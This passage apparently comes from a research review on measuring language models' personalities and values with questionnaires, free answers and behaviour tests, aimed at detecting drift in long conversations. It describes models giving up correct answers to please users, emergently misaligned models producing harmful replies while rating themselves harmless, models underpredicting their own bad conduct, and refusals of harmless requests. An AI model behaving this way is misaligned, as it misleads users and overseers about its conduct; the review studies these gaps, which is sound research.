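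Zheng, Wang and colleagues put more weight on a third figure, an agreement of 0.88 when they reversed the scale for GPT-4-Turbo, the model that scored the sentences. This figure measures how consistently GPT-4-Turbo scores an answer, not how consistently it describes itself.

*Personality Vector* (2025), a study that alters models' personalities, also collected open answers to BFI items. GPT-4o scored them on a five-point scale, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with human judgments. The models also wrote 300-word self-introductions, which the researchers scored by counting words associated with each trait. Because the model chooses what to mention, an introduction that doesn't mention anxiety provides little evidence about neuroticism.

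### Whether a self-portrait predicts the model's choices

A longer self-description might reveal more than a single sentence. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 110 questions with two options, such as whether it preferred a memorable rounded figure or the exact decimal figure for a headline. It also described itself in 100, 500 or 2,000 words. The researchers then gave the description to other models to see whether they would make the same choices as the model that wrote it.

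A similarity score of 1 means that two models choose each option equally often on every question. Most pairs of models are already fairly similar, so the useful comparison is with the second row of the table.

| Who answered the questions | What it had read | Similarity to the author |
|---|---|---|
| The author again | No description | 0.98 |
| Other models | No description | 0.89 |
| Other models | The author's 500-word self-description | 0.88 |
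| Other models | A list of the author's answers | 0.96 |
| The author again | Its own 500-word self-description | 0.92 |

The self-descriptions, whatever their length, didn't make the other models choose more like the model that wrote them. The other models could imitate that model when they had a list of its answers, so they weren't simply ignoring the text. Babu and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show that the descriptions are false. A model may truthfully call itself careful and honest without helping another model choose between two ways to phrase a headline.

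The result was different when a model had an assigned character. The researchers wrote three short policies, one of them for a cautious "guardian" that defers to human oversight. When models followed a policy and then described themselves, their descriptions raised the similarity by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). But these models had the policy in their context and could restate it. The assigned characters also differed more from the other models' usual choices, which left more room for improvement.

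In studies where a system prompt sets the character, a stable self-description is weak evidence against drift if the prompt is still in the context. The model can use the prompt to write nearly the same self-description at message 200 as at message 10, even if its ordinary replies no longer fit the character.

The last row of the table shows another risk. On average, reading its own self-description moved a model away from its usual choices slightly more than reading unrelated prose of about the same length did. Self-descriptions, like rating items, therefore belong in a copy of the conversation that the researcher discards.

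*The Quine Test* compares self-portraits with choices, but no study seems to have compared a model's ratings of itself with its own free self-portrait at several points in one conversation. Martorell and Bianchi come closest, although they compared ratings with internal activity instead of a written portrait. Even where a rating clearly rose with the internal measure of the same state during the preceding reply, the measure explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. It explained about 14% when taken after the question, just as the model began its answer. The ratings were so more closely related to the model's reaction to the question than to its state during the reply.

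### Five scorers and one set of answers

Supporters of text-based measurement think it can avoid response bias. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) argues that its method reduces this bias because it extracts statements about values from a text and judges them, rather than relying on self-report. But the person or program scoring the text can also make errors.

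Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free-text answers with five methods. Two methods started with the extraction step from generative psychometrics. One of these then used ValueLlama to classify whether each extracted statement supported or opposed a value, and the other used DeBERTa, a text classifier, to detect only whether a value was present. Two more methods applied DeBERTa directly, one to single sentences and the other to the whole answer. The fifth, FULCRA, estimated all ten values from the whole answer.

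| Scorer | Answers in which it found any value | Same top value as DeBERTa on sentences | Leading values overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, then ValueLlama | 53% | 31% | Benevolence, security, conformity |
| Extraction, then DeBERTa | 96% | 59% | Universalism, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa on sentences | 97% | – | Security, conformity, benevolence |
| DeBERTa on the whole answer | 97% | 82% | Security, conformity, benevolence |
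| FULCRA | 97% | 32% | Benevolence, security, self-direction |

Universalism ranked first with one scorer and ninth with another, although both scored the same extracted statements. Such disagreements arise when scorers label the same answer differently. When an answer mentioned that something was illegal and that the person might be arrested, one scorer labeled it conformity and another labeled it security. DeBERTa labeled an answer about responsibility for the environment as universalism, while ValueLlama detected no value in it.

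To check the scorers, three people labelled 200 of the answers. They agreed with each other only moderately, at about 0.4, where 0 is chance. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of value dilemmas, cites this kind of disagreement as a reason to map open answers back to fixed options. Against the majority label, FULCRA scored 0.81 out of 1 for detecting which values were present, though only 91 of its answers were available. Extraction followed by DeBERTa scored 0.63, and extraction followed by ValueLlama scored 0.33.

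ValueLlama scored low partly because it was built for a different task, judging support and opposition. Still, the correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 between free answers and the other formats depend on its labels. Values it missed could have made the free answers look less like the ratings and choices than they were. None of the models met the researchers' requirement for showing that ratings and free answers to the same situation express the same values, because ValueLlama found no value in too many of the texts.

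### How the scorer can create or hide drift

Scoring errors that stay the same throughout a conversation cancel out, like a constant response bias. But the errors may change if, for example, replies become shorter or more casual over two hundred messages and the scorer misses values more often in them.

Suppose a model responds to 100 situations at each point in a conversation. One scorer gives each response +1 if it supports the value of security, −1 if it opposes security, and 0 if the scorer doesn't detect security. A second scorer gives 1 whenever it detects security, whether the response supports or opposes it.

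| | Supports | Opposes | Not detected | Average, first scorer | Average, second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Message 200, shorter replies | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Message 200, some replies oppose security | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the second row, both scorers show a fall. This drift is false if security is still as high a priority for the model but its answers express it too briefly for the scorers to detect. In the third row, where the model has begun to argue against security in some answers, the first scorer shows the same fall and the second shows no change. To distinguish these cases, a study can report how often the scorer detects a value separately from how often the text supports it. In STONIC's free answers, for instance, ValueLlama detected self-direction most often, in 28% of answers, but with mixed support. It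 detected universalism in fewer than 5%, nearly always with support.

Reporting only the leading value can also be misleading. FULCRA found several values in 96% of the answers, and its top two scores typically differed by only 0.00024, so a trivial rewording could change the leading value from benevolence to security. A scorer that assigns at most one value to nearly every text may instead miss a second value that becomes more prominent during the conversation.

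A general-purpose language model used as a scorer can also have response biases. In *LMLPA*, Llama 3 agreed well with three human raters (correlations of 0.75 to 0.84). But when the researchers reversed its rating scale, its agreement with its own earlier scores was only 0.28, and they stopped using the model. A scorer can agree well with people in one layout and still give scores that depend on the layout. Researchers can score each answer with the scale in both directions, as with self-ratings.

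It also helps to save all the texts and score them together at the end, in random order and with the same version of the scorer, so that an update to the scoring model doesn't look like drift. People should check a sample from both early and late in the conversation, because a scorer that works well on formal early replies may do worse on casual later ones. If two scorers disagree about the direction of a change, reading the texts is more useful than averaging the scores.

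In STONIC, Chetvergov and colleagues also ran a comparison that needs no scorer. They later offered each model its own free answer alongside the written responses, in both orders. On a scale from −1 (always the written response) to +1 (always its own), the 17 configurations with enough data scored between 0.51 and 0.93, with a median of 0.79. The models may have recognised their own style or preferred a fuller answer, so these scores don't prove that they have stable values.

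But the method could be adapted to measure drift. A researcher could save the free answers from message 10 and, on a copy of the conversation at message 200, have the model choose between them and the written responses. If the model now rejects answers it preferred at message 10, its preferences in these situations have changed. This conclusion doesn't depend on how a scorer would label the values involved. The researcher could first rewrite all the responses to a similar length and tone to rule out a change in preference for length or style.

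## Questionnaire scores compared with what models do

Researchers who track a model's agreeableness through a conversation usually want to know how it treats its users. Questionnaire ratings show this only if they rise and fall with the model's behavior. Studies that test this differ in the behavior they measure, using replies to everyday questions, advice on dilemmas, or tasks borrowed from psychology.

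### Ratings and the replies a model is likely to write

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares the self-ratings of eight open-weight models with replies from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice columns, with five possible replies to each. The models, which have 4 to 235 billion parameters, rated themselves on two forms of the PVQ and two of the BFI. The dataset's creators determined what each reply expresses by having 681 people fill in the PVQ-21 and the BFI-10 and rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as benevolent, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores identified with it more (a correlation of at least 0.30).

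The researchers then calculated the log-probability of each reply, which is higher the more likely a model is to write exactly that text. They averaged these figures for each value and trait to get a ranking for each model, then compared it with the rankings from the questionnaires. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Rankings compared | Average over eight models | Lowest and highest model |
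|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| Replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |
| Replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 | −0.50 to 0.90 |
| Replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 | −0.80 to 0.90 |

Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, but the models' replies matched neither very well. In all eight models, power was higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the PVQ-40. Most other differences varied from model to model, so no fixed correction would turn questionnaire scores into likely replies.

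The Big Five correlations for single models are erratic because they rank only five traits, so swapping two adjacent traits changes the correlation by 0.1. Qwen3-235B's replies had a correlation of 0.90 with its BFI-44 ranking and 0.05 with its BFI-10 ranking.

Reply length may also have lowered the correlations. The researchers scored each reply by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 40-token reply scores −40 and a 60-token reply scores −60, whatever values they express. A value with long replies would therefore rank low. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers divided each score by the number of tokens, but this doesn't correct for some texts being more predictable than others for reasons unrelated to values.

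This problem is smaller in a drift study, because a researcher can calculate the probabilities of the same replies on copies of the conversation at messages 10 and 200, and the effect of reply length largely cancels. If the conversation has become more casual, all the formal replies may have become less likely, so the researcher should compare the change for each value with the average change over all replies.

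### Whether items give away what they measure

The researchers attribute the gap to how openly questionnaire items show what they measure. The BFI item "has a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness. A Value Portrait reply about whether to bring a girlfriend along to a weekly cinema outing with a friend is also related to agreeableness, but its wording doesn't suggest the trait. A model that recognises the trait can give consistent, flattering answers to all the items that measure it without behaving that way elsewhere.

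The ratings fit this account. The value an item belongs to explained 53% of the differences between a model's ratings on the PVQ-40, compared with about 23% for random labels. It explained about 4% of the differences between the probabilities of the replies, no more than random labels did. When people rated the same replies, the values explained 8% of the differences, compared with 2% for random labels, so the replies contain some information about values. But length affects log-probabilities in a way it doesn't affect people's ratings, so it could have hidden a pattern this weak in the models.

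Seven of the models also judged whether an item measures a given trait or value. On an accuracy index from 0 to 1, they averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for Value Portrait.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers reworded all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make their subject less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the BFI-44, the share of differences explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, and it fell in only five of the models. The rewording also disguised the PVQ items less well, since the models' recognition index fell from 0.70 to 0.63, compared with 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI.

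The experiment supports the explanation for the BFI, but the new items are also narrower. A talkative person doesn't necessarily outlast everyone else in a conversation, so people too might answer the rewritten items less consistently. Average agreement between questionnaires and replies rose after the rewriting, which is better evidence that the old wording was part of the problem.

Chat training seems to make the obvious items more influential. The researchers compared four models before and after chat training. On the original PVQ-40, the share explained by the value rose from 42% to 61%, while on the rewritten items it stayed at about 45%. Scores for socially approved traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in the models' replies they rose in seven and fell in five.

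In a drift study, a model might recognise the BFI at message 200 and give its usual answers even though its replies to the user have become less agreeable, so the scores would miss the change. Asking the original items and disguised versions on separate copies of the conversation would show whether answers to the disguised items change more.

### Items about a chatbot's own habits

Another possible reason for the gap is that the BFI and PVQ ask about human lives. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a new chat, and derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying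 within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and firm opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help). The scales all had an alpha of at least 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards.

Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

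| Trait | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models largely agreed about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that their self-ratings could have reflected. Because the human ratings contain errors, even perfect self-ratings would have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The actual correlation was far lower, averaging 0.09. The failure is clearest for guardedness, which people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

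Verbosity is a partial exception. With only 25 models, its correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies, compared with 0.35 for how often a model offered further help. The scale kept few reverse-keyed items, so almost all of a model's general tendency to agree is included in its score.

Models' self-ratings of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. A study that used only model judges would have made the self-ratings look fairly valid. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the closer match with the judges. Perhaps similar training has given models a shared idea of what a responsive assistant is like, which they apply to themselves and to each other. The difference between the two correlations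 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons and calls the pattern suggestive.

His questionnaire also included 60 items that describe a situation and offer four possible reactions. How the models ranked on these items was almost unrelated to how they ranked on direct statements about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07. So part of the apparent gap between what models say about themselves and what they do may come from the difference in answer format.

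### Advice on dilemmas built from the items

A questionnaire item is fairly general, so a test of behavior may miss what the item is about. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by building each test from one item. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and rewrote them to describe what the model advises. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model recommends doing so. They removed statements that couldn't be rewritten this way, such as those about sweating when anxious, and kept 155.

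A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one course of action in line with the statement and one against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. Ten other people chose the action they preferred in each dilemma.

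The 25 models were told to recommend one action and answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words. A judge model matched each answer to one of the two actions, and it was correct in all 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't looked at their savings or work schedule. All the people preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking because "life's too short".

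Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their recommendations only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model that generally favours caution may still recommend quick action when almost everyone would. All 25 models rated their impulsiveness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these dilemmas.

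This contrast between levels is weaker evidence than it seems. The share of impulsive advice depends on how attractive the impulsive action is in each dilemma, so 50% doesn't correspond to the midpoint of the rating scale. Also, even when people were evenly divided, a model gave the same advice in about 91% of its answers on average, which can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Comparing the models' rankings avoids both problems. If self-ratings were accurate, models that rated themselves as more impulsive should have given more impulsive advice than the others, but often they did not.

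### Card games, confidence and moral dilemmas

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the BFI, a questionnaire on self-regulation, and tasks that psychologists had developed for people. To measure risk-taking, the researchers had the models decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards add points and bad ones subtract them. For social bias, the models paired names typical of two groups with positive or negative words. For honesty, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence twice, which shows whether the confidence is justified and whether it is stable. For sycophancy, they judged a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

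The researchers used studies of people to derive an expected direction for most links between a trait and a task, such as more risk-taking with higher extraversion. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50% that random directions would give.

With a 5% significance threshold, about 5% of the links would be significant by chance, so finding 24% suggests that ratings and task behavior are not completely unrelated. But the links changed from task to task and from model to model, which limits their use for prediction. A stable link could be useful even if it ran in the opposite direction to the one in humans. For example, if agreeable ratings reliably went with less sycophancy in a particular model, a researcher could predict one from the other.

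The study's design may have made links between questionnaire scores and behaviour hard to find. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using runs with three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. Much of the variation between these runs is probably noise. If a model rates itself 4 instead of 5 in one run, there is little reason to expect it to turn over fewer cards in another. A drift study also compares a model with itself, but these runs included no conversation that could change both its ratings and its behaviour.

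Larger models did better. The links ran in the human direction in 43–50% of cases for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's figure was clearly above chance, and with twelve models, one such result could be luck. But the three highest figures all came from large models, so a real improvement with size is plausible.

### Questions about AI agents in general

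A model's prediction about itself can also be accurate because of general knowledge. Most chatbots apologise readily, so a model's prediction that it will apologise may be right even if it uses no information specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated general knowledge from self-knowledge by asking the same question about the model and about "capable AI agents in general".

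They used nine tests of conduct, including tests of sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each test consists of many situations. In the sycophancy test, the situations are school and university subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model has to predict this rate for each subject. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates, averaged over the tests and twelve model configurations. The configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

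| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with conduct |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations, choice of the one with the higher rate for itself | 0.22 |
| Its own results in other situations, question about itself | 0.19 |
| The same results, forecast by a different model | 0.28 |
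| The exact test questions, question about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

Questions about AI agents in general predicted a model's conduct at least as well as questions about the model itself. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves correlated with their own conduct at 0.27 and with other models' conduct at 0.25, so there was almost no sign that they had special knowledge of themselves. There were differences between models to know about, since up to 97% of the reliable variation on the tests with tools and company rules was specific to each model.

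The answer format affected the result here as well. When asked for a rate, models often predicted no bad conduct in any situation. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to the user on any subject. Such constant answers count as a correlation of zero. When models instead had to choose between two situations, they could not deny everything, and the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

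On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is less reliable than the others.

These questions are about how often models do specific things, so the study doesn't test the BFI or PVQ directly. Its control would still be useful in a drift study, where the researcher can ask each question about AI agents in general on another copy of the conversation. If the model's answers about itself and about AI agents shift by the same amount between messages 10 and 200, it may be using numbers differently or have changed its view of AI agents, and there is no sign of a change in how it sees itself in particular.

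### Evidence that self-ratings can be accurate

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case for questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025 and reaches the same main conclusions. The team gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and values. A psychological test needs many respondents, so they created 1,250 per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with different instructions and answer formats.

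They then checked the scores as psychologists would for people. Answers to items on the same trait should agree, and scores from two questionnaires for the same trait should correlate with each other more than with scores for other traits. Scores from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, but near zero in models without chat training. Conscientiousness in Flan-PaLM 540B also correlated with valuing achievement (0.74) and conformity (0.73), much as it does in people.

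Response bias can't easily explain these results, because on a questionnaire as balanced as the IPIP-NEO-300 it would have made the answers within a scale inconsistent. This may have happened with the PaLM model without chat training, whose alpha fell as low as −0.55 on one scale. But if models recognise what an item measures, their scores on two questionnaires with obvious purposes will agree whether or not the answers predict what the models do.

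Serapio-García and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with texts the models wrote, because the scores might agree only with those from other questionnaires. Four models played 2,250 characters, described with adjectives such as "extremely talkative", and wrote social media posts. Software that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Across the characters, its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

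However, the same description produced both the scores and the posts. If the level of a trait in the description correlates at 0.9 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the posts, the score and the posts will correlate at 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 even if nothing else connects them. These values are realistic, since the first correlation was at least 0.80 in nearly all the models tested and the second averaged between 0.68 and 0.82. The result therefore shows that a model can follow a description in both formats, but not that its ratings predict its conduct when no description is given. Han and colleagues found that assigned personas changed ratings far more than conduct in their tasks.

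Other evidence comes from models whose behavior researchers changed through training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated areas. They later trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

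At each stage, the models answered 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. A judge model scored ten replies to each prompt, and only the most harmful reply's score was used. The models also rated themselves on six pairs of opposites, such as harmless or harmful, in four formats: a choice between the two words, a Likert rating, a number, and an answer to an unrelated question, where each word was represented by a language and the model answered in one of the two. The table shows averages on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

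| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, much higher than any correlation Contreras or Blandfort and Pawar found. The third row shows an exception. After the corrective training, the trivia models rated themselves as nearly harmless but still gave many harmful replies, mainly in the two smaller sizes.

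Vaugrante and colleagues regard the match as self-awareness. A simpler possible explanation is that training makes the model give nasty answers to everything, including questions about itself, which would not require any knowledge of its other replies. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a warning sign, but it does matter for milder changes, where a model may behave slightly worse without describing itself negatively.

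*Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoids this explanation by using preferences that are neither good nor bad. Researchers trained models to make decisions, such as choosing between flats, based on randomly chosen weights for features such as size and ceiling height. The models could then report these weights in a new context without seeing their own choices. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the researchers tested whether it also improved reports about preferences the models already had. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), adding very few parameters to a model is enough to produce such self-descriptions, but the underlying representations are specific to one domain. A model that can describe how it chooses flats may therefore be no better at describing how it treats users.

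Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of questions. The training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

In all these experiments, training had changed the model's weights, whereas during a conversation only the context changes. The context includes the model's own replies, which might help it describe its recent behavior. But in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, a different model made better forecasts from the same record. A researcher with a transcript may learn more by giving it to another model than by asking the model that wrote it.

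### Whether the tests measured the right conduct

The card game is a rather indirect test of extraversion, so someone who trusts questionnaires could fairly object that it doesn't measure the trait. This objection applies less to the dilemmas, where people confirmed that each pair of actions fits the statement, or to the 2,500 replies, which people rated on the same traits as the questionnaire. In Value Portrait, people's questionnaire scores also predicted which replies they identified with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to label the replies.

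Still, a trait is a tendency over many situations, and some of the tests were small. Contreras used 20 prompts, only four for each trait, and says the correlations could be weak partly because the prompts gave the models too little opportunity to differ. People's self-ratings also match their acquaintances' ratings only moderately, so a model's self-rating of helpfulness could be as good as a person's without predicting every act of help.

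A related objection to using reply probabilities is that five prepared replies can't represent everything a model might write, and a model may never produce any of them. To check how realistic they were, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every question and ranked all 15 by probability. The most likely prepared reply typically came fourth, so at least one was usually plausible. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* places the method between a questionnaire and unconstrained behavior. The exact correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 depend on this method, but the general finding does not, because Contreras found similar gaps in replies that the models wrote freely, as did Taubenfeld and colleagues.

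What the studies compared seems to matter more than how they measured conduct.

| Study | Scores compared across | Match between self-description and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | traits or values within one model | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Contreras | 25 models | 0.09 |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 models | rankings often differ |
| Han and colleagues | runs of one model | 52% of significant links in the human direction |
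| Blandfort and Pawar | situations for one model | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 2,250 assigned characters | 0.67 |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | 15 trained versions of three models | 0.79 |

The two high figures come from studies in which researchers deliberately made the models very different. Ordinary models differ much less, and noise and response bias easily obscure their small differences. Questionnaires may therefore detect a dramatic change during a conversation, such as a model turning hostile, but miss the gradual shifts that researchers studying drift usually look for.

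None of these studies measured ratings and conduct at two points of a long conversation. Ratings that match conduct poorly across models could still track changes within each model. Suppose one model rates its caution at 2 and refuses 40% of borderline requests, while another rates its caution at 4 and refuses 10%. The ratings would look misleading in a comparison of the two models. But if a long conversation raises both ratings by one point and both refusal rates by 15 percentage points, the ratings track the change correctly, because each model's constant error cancels out. Testing this would require counting refusals on copies of many conversations at both points and correlating the change in refusals with the change in ratings.

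## Whether scores and conduct change together when a persona is changed on purpose

Researchers can test whether a model's ratings track change by changing the model on purpose instead of waiting for it to drift. They can give it a character, train it on new data or alter its activations, and measure both its ratings and its conduct before and after.

Changing a persona on purpose is a more direct test of whether a questionnaire can detect drift than comparing models, because a questionnaire that ranks models correctly may still fail to detect a change within one of them. Suppose cautious models learn in training to describe themselves as cautious, and bold models learn to describe themselves as bold. Their ratings would match their conduct at message 10. But if they repeat the same self-description at message 200, the ratings won't show any change in conduct since message 10.

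A deliberate change can have four outcomes, each with a different meaning for a drift study.

| Questionnaire scores | Conduct | If this happened during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | The probe shows drift, and users are affected by it |
| Change | Stays the same | The probe shows drift, but only the self-description has changed |
| Stay the same | Changes | The probe shows no drift, and the researcher misses a real change |
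| Stay the same | Stays the same | The probe is right to show no drift, if both measures were sensitive enough to detect it |

Even when both change, they may change in different directions, so it isn't enough to check that both have moved.

### An agreeable character that is no more sycophantic

Han and colleagues gave their twelve chat models an agreeable persona and repeated the BFI and the sycophancy test. They then used logistic regression to see how well each measure distinguished the agreeable runs from ordinary ones. A self-rated agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a run had the agreeable persona by about 52 (β = 3.95). For sycophancy, the odds were almost unchanged (β = 0.03).

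The result was similar across three ways of writing the character, although β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so one version may have had a small effect. Models given a character with strong self-regulation likewise rated themselves higher on self-regulation but didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over. The coefficients for ratings and conduct aren't strictly comparable, because the analysis of ratings included six trait scores at once and the analysis of conduct included only one measure.

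One could object that sycophancy was the wrong conduct to test, because an agreeable character could be warm and considerate without giving up a moral judgement when a user disagrees. Characters do affect other kinds of conduct, such as the social media posts in the experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues. A character may affect how a model writes more easily than what it decides.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, addressed the concern that the Big Five are too broad by asking 11 models about specific behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with conduct at 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The Big Five predicted neither. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell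 only to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy disappeared (−0.07).

The researchers then gave the models 30 characters. In 75% of the combinations of model and task, self-ratings became more consistent across conversations. But they did not become better predictors of conduct. Their correlation with it rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty.

This experiment gives another reason to discard the copy of a conversation after a probe. Models that had just answered questions about a way of behaving tended to adopt it, and their sycophancy after the questions was unrelated to their sycophancy without them (an average correlation of −0.02). A drift study can avoid this effect by measuring ratings and conduct on separate copies. It might also find that ratings and conduct match more closely than Kocielnik and colleagues found, because both copies contain the whole earlier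 conversation, while the separate conversations in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment shared little more than a system prompt.

### Personas based on real groups of people

For some personas, survey data show how the values should change. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, seven models took on eight demographic personas, such as a right-wing person or someone over 80. The researchers compared each persona's shift in the ten Schwartz values with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey. They measured the shift using both PVQ forms and using the probabilities of the prepared replies to everyday questions. A cosine similarity of 1 means the model's values shifted in the same direction as the group's, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite direction.

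| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Man | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Woman | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

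The questionnaire scores mostly moved in the right direction, but too far. The average shift on the PVQ-40, relative to the spread of values in each profile, was 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the real groups. The models' answers seem to reflect an exaggerated picture of each group.

The reply probabilities also moved, by 0.37 on average, so both scores and conduct changed. If men value power more than the average person, women must value it less, so the expected shifts for the two groups are opposite. The match in the last column is 0.62 for women and −0.59 for men, which suggests that both personas pushed the replies in roughly the same direction. The political and educational personas show the same pattern. Perhaps adding any persona to the prompt changes the reply probabilities in a similar way, and this shared effect is larger than the differences between personas.

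A long conversation might have a similar general effect on reply probabilities, so a drift study that uses these probabilities needs a control conversation, such as the meaningless filler that Ding and colleagues used.

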